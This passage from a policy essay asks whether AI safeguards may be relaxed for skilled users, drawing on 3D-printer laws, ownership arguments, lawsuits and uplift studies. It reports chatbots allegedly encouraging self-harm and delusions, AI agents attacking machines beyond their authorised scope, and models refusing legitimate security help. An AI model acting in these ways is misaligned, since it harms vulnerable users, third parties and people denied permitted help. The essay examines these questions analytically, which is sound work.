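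California's AB 2047, which the governor signed on September 26, 2026, is more tentative. According to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter from July 2027 whether ASTM International, a private standards organization, has published a standard for blocking technology. If a published standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements. The ban on selling 3D printers without the technology begins one year after that, so if the department took the full two years, sales would remain unrestricted until at least mid-2030. If there is still no standard on July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking. Stevenson, writing for the trade site Fabbaloo in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision* (2026), considers an ASTM standard very unlikely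 and says that without one the law is "effectively neutered".

Neither state exempts skilled users of 3D printers. New York lets a business or person buy an unblocked printer once the attorney general has verified that they hold both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license. California exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry and lets the Department of Justice add other exceptions.

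The two laws are lenient toward an owner who disables the block. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* requires New York's experts to recommend ways to make this harder, but doesn't make it an offense. The digests collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that earlier versions of California's bill would have made it a crime to knowingly disable the block to make guns. Legislators removed this provision before passing the bill. Illegally making a gun remains a crime in both states, whether or not the printer has a block.

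Critics doubt that the technology can tell gun parts from other objects. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Lieb that a harmless pipe might look like part of a gun, and an S-shaped wall hanger like the part that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. In an April 2026 article opposing New York's draft, EFF pointed out that people can also evade detection easily by altering a design, splitting it into pieces or finishing the part by hand after printing, and that a determined person can build a printer from widely available equipment.

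Even a fairly accurate detector would block more harmless prints than gun parts, because so few people print guns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million print jobs are gun parts, and that the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 90 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects, so less than 1% of the blocked prints would be gun parts.

The printer also has to inspect every design, including unpublished inventions and art. If it sends the design to a remote computer for checking, the owner loses some privacy even when the print goes ahead. EFF warned in July that manufacturers could use the system to collect data and lock customers in. It did welcome some late changes to New York's law, which dropped a requirement to sell printers face to face and reduced the penalty for illegally sharing gun designs from a felony to a misdemeanor.

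Makers also object to the principle. A member of the 3D printing community quoted in Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* says, "We don't require lathes to phone home before turning metal," and adds that people who make illegal things should be prosecuted. David Tobin makes the same objection to the California bill in the headline of *Why California's 3D Printer Bill Worries the Industry* (Listek, 2026): "It Regulates a Tool, Not the Crime".

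Supporters reply that existing laws are too easy to ignore. Gun safety advocates told Lieb that printers let people who can't legally buy a gun, such as children and convicted felons, make one at home, and that a block would make this harder. An employee of Physna, which develops software for comparing shapes, said that the method is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem", though Physna would presumably profit from a mandate. Barros Farrar writes in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that supporters are betting on inconvenience, which may put off most people who would otherwise try, even if the block doesn't stop an expert.

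The friction argument answers the complaint that evasion is possible well, since locks are useful even though burglars can pick them. It doesn't answer the complaint about harmless prints, and it depends on how many people printing guns would give up after one blocked print, which nobody has measured. For now, these laws show what two legislatures think a tool may be required to block, but they aren't evidence that the blocking will work.

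Mill discussed a similar problem, the sale of poisons. Because people also bought poisons for useful purposes, he opposed both banning them and requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase. He suggested that sellers record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would help the police without stopping an honest buyer. By that reasoning, a serial number on a homemade gun is easier to justify than a printer that blocks wall hangers.

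### Does it matter who owns the tool?

Hartford's case for uncensored models was that a computer should do what its owner wants, as a knife or a car does. "It's my computer" is a good reply to paternalism. If only the owner is at risk, others need a strong reason to interfere, and an even stronger one if the owner is skilled.

Appealing to ownership is a much weaker reply when other people are at risk, because ownership has never included a right to use a thing however one likes. In a well-known 1961 essay on ownership, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré listed a duty not to use a thing harmfully alongside the rights to possess, use and sell it. Even Robert Nozick, one of the strongest modern defenders of property rights, remarked that owning a knife doesn't entitle anyone to leave it in another person's chest. For example, the owner of a diesel truck also owns its exhaust filter but may not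 remove it.

An owner who wants to put others at risk therefore needs further justification. The people at risk might have agreed to it. The risk might be very small, or it might be one that people all impose on one another for a shared benefit, as drivers do. It also helps if the owner can compensate anyone who gets hurt. The owner of an altered truck would struggle to make any of these arguments, because the neighbors didn't agree to the risk and gain nothing from the extra horsepower.

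Defenders of ownership can reply, as Hartford and the maker with the lathe do, that we should leave the tool alone and punish whoever causes harm with it. This works when we can trace the harm to a person and punishment or compensation is an adequate remedy. It fails for trucks, since nobody can trace a child's asthma to one of 550,000 exhaust pipes. It works better for printers, because an unblocked printer harms nobody until someone chooses to make a gun with it, and the police can often identify who fired a gun even if they can't trace the gun. But an arrest doesn't undo a killing, so there is still some reason to act earlier.

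Ownership also supports part of the makers' case. Most printer owners will never make a gun, so a printer that scans their designs intrudes on them to stop somebody else. The harm principle doesn't forbid this, but legislators should have to show that the block prevents enough harm to justify the intrusion.

### Where the law accepts risks to other people

The law is much less strict about third parties than the diesel case alone suggests. Emissions standards allow every truck to pollute to some extent, and the amount is a political decision. In 2026 the EPA proposed repealing pollution standards for heavy trucks. In comments published by the environmental group NRDC (2026), opponents estimated that if 20% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid that cleans their exhaust, the extra NOx from 2027 to 2055 would cause 156,000 to 347,000 premature deaths. This is an advocacy estimate for a hypothetical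 case, but it suggests how much third-party harm can depend on a rule the government may change.

Guns are an even clearer example. Only about a third of US states ban or regulate homemade guns without serial numbers, according to Lieb, and gun shops legally sell weapons that are far more reliable than most printed ones. The printer laws apply to sales, so people can also keep using unblocked printers they already own.

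The law sometimes lets people endanger others because they are skilled. Drivers kill thousands of pedestrians in the United States every year, and states still license anyone who passes a test, usually on condition that the car is insured. But speed limits and vehicle standards apply to skilled drivers too, and a license doesn't entitle anyone to disconnect the brake lights.

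## Sort each AI safeguard by who would be hurt without it

Providers don't separate the rules that protect the user from the rules that protect everyone else. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect in its current form on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, lists erotic chats and chemical weapons among the same "universal" prohibitions. A good argument for lifting the first ban may be no argument at all for lifting the second, so we have to test the blade-guard argument on one safeguard at a time. Four questions are enough to sort most of them:

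1. What does the safeguard block?
2. What harm would follow if it didn't?
3. Who would bear that harm?
4. Has that person agreed to the risk, knowing what it is?

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. One has a headache and has already taken several tablets. The other wants to put tablets in a relative's food. Their questions may be identical, but a refusal protects the user in the first case and the relative in the second. A safeguard that prevents both harms therefore belongs in both categories. The risk of poisoning doesn't settle how the chatbot should treat everyone who asks. The packet already gives the maximum dose, so refusing to state it would do little for the relative and might hurt the person with the headache.

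The table below applies the questions to ten safeguards. The rules come from Anthropic's policy, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last changed in December 2024), and OpenAI. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI also launched a version of its chatbot for users under 18 in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version is not allowed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

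| Safeguard | Harm it prevents | Who bears the harm, and did they agree? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and drug information: a qualified person must review personal medical advice (Anthropic) | Wrong diagnosis or dose | The patient, often the user; agrees only if the risk is clear | Mostly user-protecting |
| Self-harm: no content that facilitates it (Google) | Injury or death | The user, who may be unable to consent in a crisis | User-protecting |
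| Adult fiction: no sexually explicit content (Anthropic) | Unwanted effects on the reader | An adult reader agrees; a child can't | User-protecting or provider-only |
| Emotional dependence: no romantic language or implied feelings (ChatGPT for Teens) | Isolation, unhealthy attachment | The user, here a minor | User-protecting |
| Sexual images of real people: none without consent (Google) | Humiliation, blackmail | The person shown; no | Third-party |
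| Fraud: no scams or deceptive impersonation (Google) | Lost money | The person deceived; no | Third-party |
| Cyberattack: no break-ins without the system owner's permission (Anthropic) | Stolen data, broken services | The owner and the owner's customers; no | Third-party |
| Biological weapons: no design or production (Anthropic) | Mass death | The public; no | Third-party |
| Mass surveillance: no tracking of people without consent (Anthropic) | Lost privacy, persecution | The people watched; no | Third-party |
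| Embarrassing content: protect the company's reputation (OpenAI) | Bad publicity | The provider | Provider-only |

Anthropic and Google already ask the fourth question when a third party is at risk. Anthropic lets security researchers attack a system if its owner has authorized the test, and it permits tracking that people have opted into, such as fraud checks on their bank accounts. The companies are less consistent about consent when the user bears the risk. Anthropic's ban on erotic chats applies even to consenting adults. Google also prohibits content made for sexual gratification, but says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Like OSHA's exception for cutting dadoes, these exceptions depend on the task, not on the experience of the person doing it.

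The medical rule can protect different people depending on who uses the AI. When a clinic uses Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to draft a treatment plan, the patient is a third party. Anthropic requires someone with suitable training and any legally required license to review the plan before the patient relies on it. A doctor's expertise doesn't exempt the doctor from this safeguard, because the safeguard is the doctor's review. The requirement doesn't apply to general information about how a treatment works.

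Anthropic prohibits sustained and needless cruelty toward its models. This rule doesn't fit in the table because any harm it prevents may be to the model, and nobody knows whether a model can be harmed.

### Users who can't consent, and harms that spread

Mill's man on the unsafe bridge needed only a warning, but a person in a mental health crisis may know the danger and still be in no state to decide whether to risk it. Someone who believes a delusion can't sensibly weigh the risk of having a chatbot confirm it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit filed in July 2026 in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

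Any rule that lets users switch off a self-harm safeguard has a problem, because people may most want to switch it off when they are least able to judge whether they should. A partial solution is to let people make the choice while they are well and to have it expire, just as SawStop's brake, once switched off, comes back on the next time the saw is started.

Children can't give an adult's consent either, and they use the same chatbots as adults. OpenAI tries to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would be treated as adults. A stricter system would misclassify more adults as children. So restricting a general chatbot can protect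 children even if it annoys competent adults, much as a 3D printer's scan inconveniences people who will never make a gun. These errors are a reason to improve age checks, and they justify restricting adults only as long as the checks fail often.

Some harms start with the user and reach other people. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbor is spying on him, and the chatbot agrees. At first only the man is harmed, by a false and frightening belief. If the chatbot goes on to encourage revenge, it also endangers the neighbor, who never agreed to the risk. OpenAI's Model Spec treats self-harm instructions and help with a violent act as examples of a conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. Both involve that conflict, but the user can claim the risk as their own only in the case of self-harm. A safeguard against encouraging violence is therefore a third-party safeguard,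 even if the conversation began as a private one about the user's feelings.

### Self-harm and companion chatbots

Self-harm is the best test of what the blade-guard argument can establish, because the user clearly bears most of the harm, which can be fatal. Many people also use chatbots as companions, either general products such as ChatGPT or invented characters on services such as Character.AI.

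OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these people the chatbot harmed, and the conversations may have helped some of them.

There is less evidence on whether chatbots cause the distress. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people, published in 2025. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have talked to it more.

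Most of the other evidence comes from lawsuits. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). One suit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025. His family says the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. OpenAI denies responsibility and argued in court that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

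Many more suits followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. Three of the private ones came from Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that sues technology companies. The first is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that ChatGPT brought up philosophical subjects he hadn't asked about and, over three months, persuaded him that life is suffering and death would free him. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by the chatbot made them psychotic. The group expects all three to join cases that a San Francisco court is handling together.

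Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the complaint says she went from 400 milligrams a day to zero, and no court has ruled on whether this contributed to her death. Patients may refuse a medicine, but if the schedule was dangerous and Wan trusted it, she didn't agree to a danger she didn't know about.

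The eight states make broader claims. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people trust it and use it longer. They also say OpenAI misled consumers about the risks. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said it would keep strengthening its safeguards.

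The courts haven't decided who is responsible. Character.AI has settled claims against it, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Those rulings let cases proceed but don't establish that the plaintiffs are right. In San Francisco, the families are still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally liable, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

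We can't judge how dangerous ChatGPT is from the number of lawsuits. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so any group of 800 million would have roughly 70,000 suicides a year whatever software its members used. On the other hand, most families never see the conversations, and few of those who do will sue. The suits can still provide detail about particular cases. A record of a chatbot encouraging a suicidal boy would show that a safeguard failed, even if nobody could prove that he would otherwise have lived.

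These cases also differ from a woodworker taking off a guard, because the plaintiffs mostly complain that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate safeguards. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026), for example, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Raine's case is closer to the woodworker's if OpenAI is right that he got around the safeguards, but he was 16. So the lawsuits are a reason for good default safeguards, but they don't help much in deciding whether an informed adult should be able to relax them.

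### What the blade-guard argument gets right

The argument is strong for an adult who is well and understands the risk. A novelist may need a character's suicidal thoughts to sound true. A bereaved father may want to talk about his son's death without getting a hotline number in every reply. Some people live with suicidal thoughts for years and want to discuss them frankly, and a refusal may teach them to stop mentioning the subject. In each case, the person who would relax the safeguard is also the one most likely to be hurt if that is a mistake.

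Any hobbyist may take the guard off a saw at home, and any informed adult has much the same claim to a frank conversation with a chatbot, regardless of skill. But that claim depends on knowing the risks. If the states are right that OpenAI hid known risks, its users lacked that knowledge, like the boy at the meat grinder that carried no warning.

The argument is much weaker for instructions on how to die. Most people who survive a suicide attempt don't later die by suicide, which suggests that the wish to die often passes. So withholding a method may protect someone who would choose to live a week later. A provider could let adults relax the limits on discussing suicide while still refusing to supply methods, which would give the novelist and the father most of what they want.

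### Adult content and the provider's reputation

Erotica looks like an easier case. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow it for adults, saying the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to early 2026. On March 25, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The same day, OpenAI published *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which says the company values user autonomy.

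The reasons for shelving adult mode concern different people. OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed it, partly because they feared that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The errors in age prediction raised a separate concern about children. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The Next Web reports that investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and this is the only one of these reasons that concerns the provider alone.

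As of September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and no later change was known by early December. OpenAI has instead added protections for minors. ChatGPT for Teens automatically enrolls anyone the company detects to be under 18 and has tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested these limits and found that they didn't work as promised.

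Adults therefore have looser rules than teenagers on several dangerous subjects but still can't get erotica. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) objects to the looser rules, arguing that the teen version proves OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. This reverses the blade-guard argument, but respect for adults' choices supports it equally well, since an adult who may remove a guard should also be able to ask for one.

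If age checks worked and an adult reader showed no sign of dependence, the remaining reason to refuse written erotica would be mostly the provider's image. The argument for removing the safeguard is strongest here, since no user or third party needs the protection. But it supports only allowing the removal, not requiring it. OpenAI may still decline to write erotica, just as a bookshop may decline to stock it. The company can't fairly say, however, that an adult who gets the same story from another model has endangered anybody, provided that model has lost only this one restriction.

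Few rules protect only the provider. The Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its aims, but people usually sue a company because somebody got hurt, so a rule that prevents lawsuits often prevents injuries too. Anthropic's ban on using Claude's answers to train other models without permission looks purely commercial, though Anthropic could argue that a copy made this way might lack Claude's safeguards.

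### Two sorting errors

People who dislike safeguards tend to call all of them censorship of the user. Their arguments usually take examples from the top of the table and draw a conclusion about all of it. Hartford's novel with murderers in it is a good reason to allow violent fiction, but not fraud. These arguments may also mention only the user and the company, leaving out anyone else who could be hurt. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* recounts how people used xAI's chatbot Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children. The people who needed protection were in the photographs and took no part in the conversation.

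Providers and their defenders make the opposite mistake when they describe every refusal as protection of the public. They may justify a ban on erotica by talking about biological weapons, or call a request "unsafe" without saying who would be hurt or how. It is hard to argue that the refusals in MINT Lab's experiment with unjust and absurd rules protected anyone. When American models refused to help Hugging Face examine an attack on its own servers, they left the victim with less help. A provider that claims to protect the public should be able to describe a realistic case in which granting the request would hurt someone other than the user.

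## Test whether skill makes removal safe

A practiced woodworker is probably less likely than a beginner to touch the blade on any one cut, even if experienced owners remove the guard more often. Skill helps because woodworkers want to avoid injury and use what they learn to do so. AI safeguards that protect third parties exist largely because some users want to hurt other people, and skill makes those users better at causing harm.

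### Competence and intent

A dual-use capability can serve legitimate and harmful ends through the same knowledge or actions. Finding flaws in software is a standard example. Suppose two people ask a model to search a program for a mistake that would let a stranger read other people's files. One maintains the program and wants to fix the mistake, while the other wants to steal the files. They do the same work until the model reports the flaw, and the better programmer, whichever of them that is, will probably finish first.

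Using a saw safely therefore depends mostly on competence, while using a dual-use capability safely depends mostly on intent. A clumsy thief may misunderstand the model's answer, crash the program or leave traces, and these mistakes protect the people whose files are at risk. A skilled thief makes fewer of them. A provider that knows only that a user is skilled can tell that lifting a safeguard would let that user do more, but not whether this would be good or bad.

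People now use AI for both purposes on a large scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, previews a speech by Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne credits AI with helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But Horne also warns that attackers can find and exploit old weaknesses at a "once unimaginable" scale.

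Competence still matters, because honest people have accidents. Penetration testers break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to do this on a test network and told them which machines they were allowed to attack. The researchers paired people with similar experience and let one of each pair, chosen at random, use an AI coding agent. Of the 20 people with the agent, 15 went beyond the permitted machines at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The group with the agent made 505 such attempts and the other group made 8, although four people accounted for most of the 505. Everyone with the agent had told it at the start what it was allowed to test. So even an honest expert at breaking into networks may struggle to keep an agent within bounds.

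### What a model can't see

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we can't tell whether a model is safe by looking at the model alone. One of their examples is phishing, where a fraudster's email persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and the details are attached, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write anything a fraudster could use would also have to refuse ordinary office emails.

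They conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model. An email provider can scan the attachment and a browser can block the website, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar approach to physical machines, in which traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, such as the roads, weather and speed limits for a self-driving car. By contrast, researchers working on the most advanced AI models typically study what a model might do in any context.

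People who want fewer AI safeguards can use this argument, since it suggests that refusals annoy honest users without reliably stopping dishonest ones. But it doesn't support exempting skilled users in particular. If a model can't infer a user's intent from a request, a more expert request doesn't help, because a thief who knows the field can describe a legitimate project as convincingly as a researcher can.

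The essay allows some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so the authors think models should refuse to make them. They also don't think refusal training is useless in general. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements against either kind are unhelpful.

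O'Keefe seems to be right, because some requests reveal much more about a user's intent than others. A request for an email about a deadline reveals almost nothing, but few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a deadly virus spread more easily, so a model can refuse that request without hindering many legitimate users. The severity of a failure also matters. Somebody may lose their savings if an email filter misses a phishing message, whereas a refusal by the model might be the last chance to stop a biological weapon if every outside defense misses it.

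Narayanan and Kapoor have largely kept their position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they didn't oppose training models to refuse, which can deter casual attackers, but they argued that defenses should concentrate on the places where attackers use a model's output. In a later reply to a critic, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they call nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. They prefer resilience, meaning many defenses spread across society, and warn that governments that neglect it may have to take harsher and less effective measures later. In November 2026, writing with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they called resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

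### "The information is already available"

A better argument for removing safeguards than the user's skill is that a malicious user could get the same help elsewhere. This argument depends on marginal risk, the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a library book contains the same instructions, a model that withholds them protects hardly anyone.

Some proposed safety standards use this idea. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counts only uplift, the increase in an attacker's capability over what search engines, published research and forums already offer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the added risk minimal if an open-weight model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. It also says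 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

The argument that a safeguard blocks only what anyone can easily find is often right, as with the maximum dose printed on a packet of painkillers. But it doesn't depend on skill, so it supports removing the safeguard for a beginner as much as for an expert.

This argument can also weaken the case for removing the safeguard. If an unrestricted model is no better than a search engine, honest experts gain little from it either. They want the safeguard removed because the model is faster than a search, answers follow-up questions and can work out why an attempt failed. A malicious user would want the same advantages. A defender of removal can reply that the two groups don't gain equally, because criminals can take their time and buy tools from each other, while a company under attack, as Hugging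 Face was, needs help immediately.

Marginal risk also depends on what we compare a model with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, as scientists have already done in published work. Each novice could use only one model, under a false name. Some got Beam, which hadn't launched yet, and others got Kimi K3, which already existed. Beam's users scored lower, and the report concludes that neither model materially helps novices, with the caveat that the sample was small and included a large outlier.

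This comparison shows what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available, which is a sensible thing for Beam's developer to ask. But if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

### What models add in biology

Two trials of models from around mid-2025 gave very different results. The more realistic one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory. It gave 153 people with little lab experience 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that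 normally screen for dangerous requests.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded that this comparison could have missed even a fairly large effect. The researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot. People with models tended to get further through the steps, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

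The other trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 novices on problems that people could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The safeguards don't seem to have been much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

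Both results make sense if the models were good at supplying knowledge but couldn't replace practice in a lab. Lack of practice may be becoming less of a barrier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting lab work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's finding that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". Much stronger models have also come out since the two trials.

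Neither trial measured how much a model would help a trained biologist who meant harm, which is what matters most for a rule that exempts experts. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give, and a more capable user might get more of it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and similarly well-equipped groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they can already do so much. But even a modest improvement could matter more when they also have specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon from one in a million to two in a million, and raises an expert's from 10% to 11%. The novice gains more in relative terms, but the expert's extra percentage point adds 10,000 times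 as much risk.

### What models add in cyberattacks

Studies of hacking show how quickly such results go out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical skills, and half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost no one completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the study's estimates were generally not statistically significant.

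Refusals made some difference in this trial. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that training models to refuse deters casual attackers more than determined ones.

Four weeks after that study, the same group published a much more worrying one. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human participants and concluded that AI as of April 2026 made offensive capabilities far more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise.

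Other studies suggest that skilled people still get more out of AI. In the penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues, people with the agent averaged 65.95 points and people without it averaged 26.75. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent got into the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The agent couldn't get in when the researchers ran it alone, so the people contributed something important. The person with the highest score worked without AI.

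*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts gave AI better instructions and got better results, while novices' poor instructions led to errors and failed tasks. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, reported that elite teams with AI finished challenges three to four times as fast. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the data covered 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents, and that less skilled teams did worse with AI than experienced ones. Teams that bring AI agents to a competition may differ from the others in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

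These studies differ on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. But the blade-guard argument holds only if skill makes removing safeguards safer, and none of the studies found that it does. At most, they suggest that experts sometimes gain less from AI because they could already do the damage.

Skill may soon matter less than any of these studies suggest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI hadn't planted a way in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

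AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. But if an attacker only has to state a goal and pay $168, intent is the main difference between a safe user and a dangerous one.

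Real attacks have begun to increase too. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by November 24 the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined programs built for authorized security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

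The NCSC said that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses and gained no new capability from the tools. It still described "an uplift in capability", because the tools worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned from their failures immediately and cost little to run. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might not last.

These findings count against the argument that the information is already available. Attacks rose even though the attackers apparently learned nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere. Knowing how to break into a badly protected system doesn't enable someone to try thousands of them cheaply without getting tired, so a measure of marginal risk has to include speed, cost and persistence as well as information. But the findings also support Narayanan and Kapoor, since the NCSC said that good security practice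 could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

### Weighing the gains against the harm

A provider deciding whether to lift a safeguard that protects third parties has to weigh honest users' gains against the harm malicious users might do. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people ask for removal and 100 of them (1 in 10,000) are malicious. Most of those 100 would fail anyway or could do the same harm without the model, so removal enables only one of them to do harm. If each of the 999,900 honest users gains $100, mostly in saved time, the total gain is about $100 million. Removal is then worthwhile only if the average harm done by such a malicious user is below about $100 million.

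To see how the result depends on each number, let *m* be the malicious share, *d* the share of malicious users for whom removal makes the difference, *b* the gain to each honest user and *H* the average harm when removal does make the difference. Removal pays if

*m* × *d* × *H* < (1 − *m*) × *b*,

which means that *H* must be below (1 − *m*) × *b* ÷ (*m* × *d*).

| What changes | Removal pays if the average harm is below about |
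|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million |
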